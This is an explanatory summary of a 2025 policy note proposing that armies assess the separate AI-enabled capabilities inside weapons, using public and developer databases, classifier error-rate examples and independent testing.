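In *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) propose that armies assess the separate capabilities inside a weapon, such as navigation or target recognition, instead of asking whether the whole weapon is autonomous. They don't take a side on when to field such weapons. They wrote the policy note for an international commission on military AI that the Dutch government set up, but it doesn't represent the commission's view.

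A public database would describe each capability under four headings: what it is, its intended uses, the programming techniques behind it and its known risks. The developers of each weapon would keep a second, probably secret database with 11 headings. These would cover the same four topics for that weapon, its internal components, its external components (such as networks and users' inputs), and the risks and duties at each of five stages: design, procurement, testing, training and deployment.

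Conn and colleagues use facial recognition as an example. Testers should ask whether the system can tell that a person is wounded or surrendering, how disguises affect it, and what a recognition rate of 96 per cent means. The last question also applies to the river. If a classifier recognises 96 per cent of tanks and mistakes 4 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks, then with three tanks and 20 civilian vehicles it will mark, on average, 2.9 tanks and 0.8 civilian vehicles. More than a fifth of the vehicles it marks are therefore civilian.

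The approach could make updates easier to handle, because testers would know which entries a new classifier affects. They would also have to test how the classifier works with the other capabilities. A munition with navigation, obstacle avoidance, target recognition and communication has six pairs of capabilities, three of which involve recognition. Ten capabilities make 45 pairs, and some failures may occur only when three or more capabilities interact. Conn and colleagues, who call their headings a starting point, include such interactions in the weapon's database but don't say how many combinations to test or what failure rate is acceptable.

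A weapon's database is only as good as the information its developers enter. A company has little reason to list a risk that could lose it a contract, so an army would need independent testers with access to the secret version of the database. The army could then use their results to decide on each capability separately. For example, it might let the weapon navigate by itself now but keep a person choosing the targets until the classifier has passed its trials.
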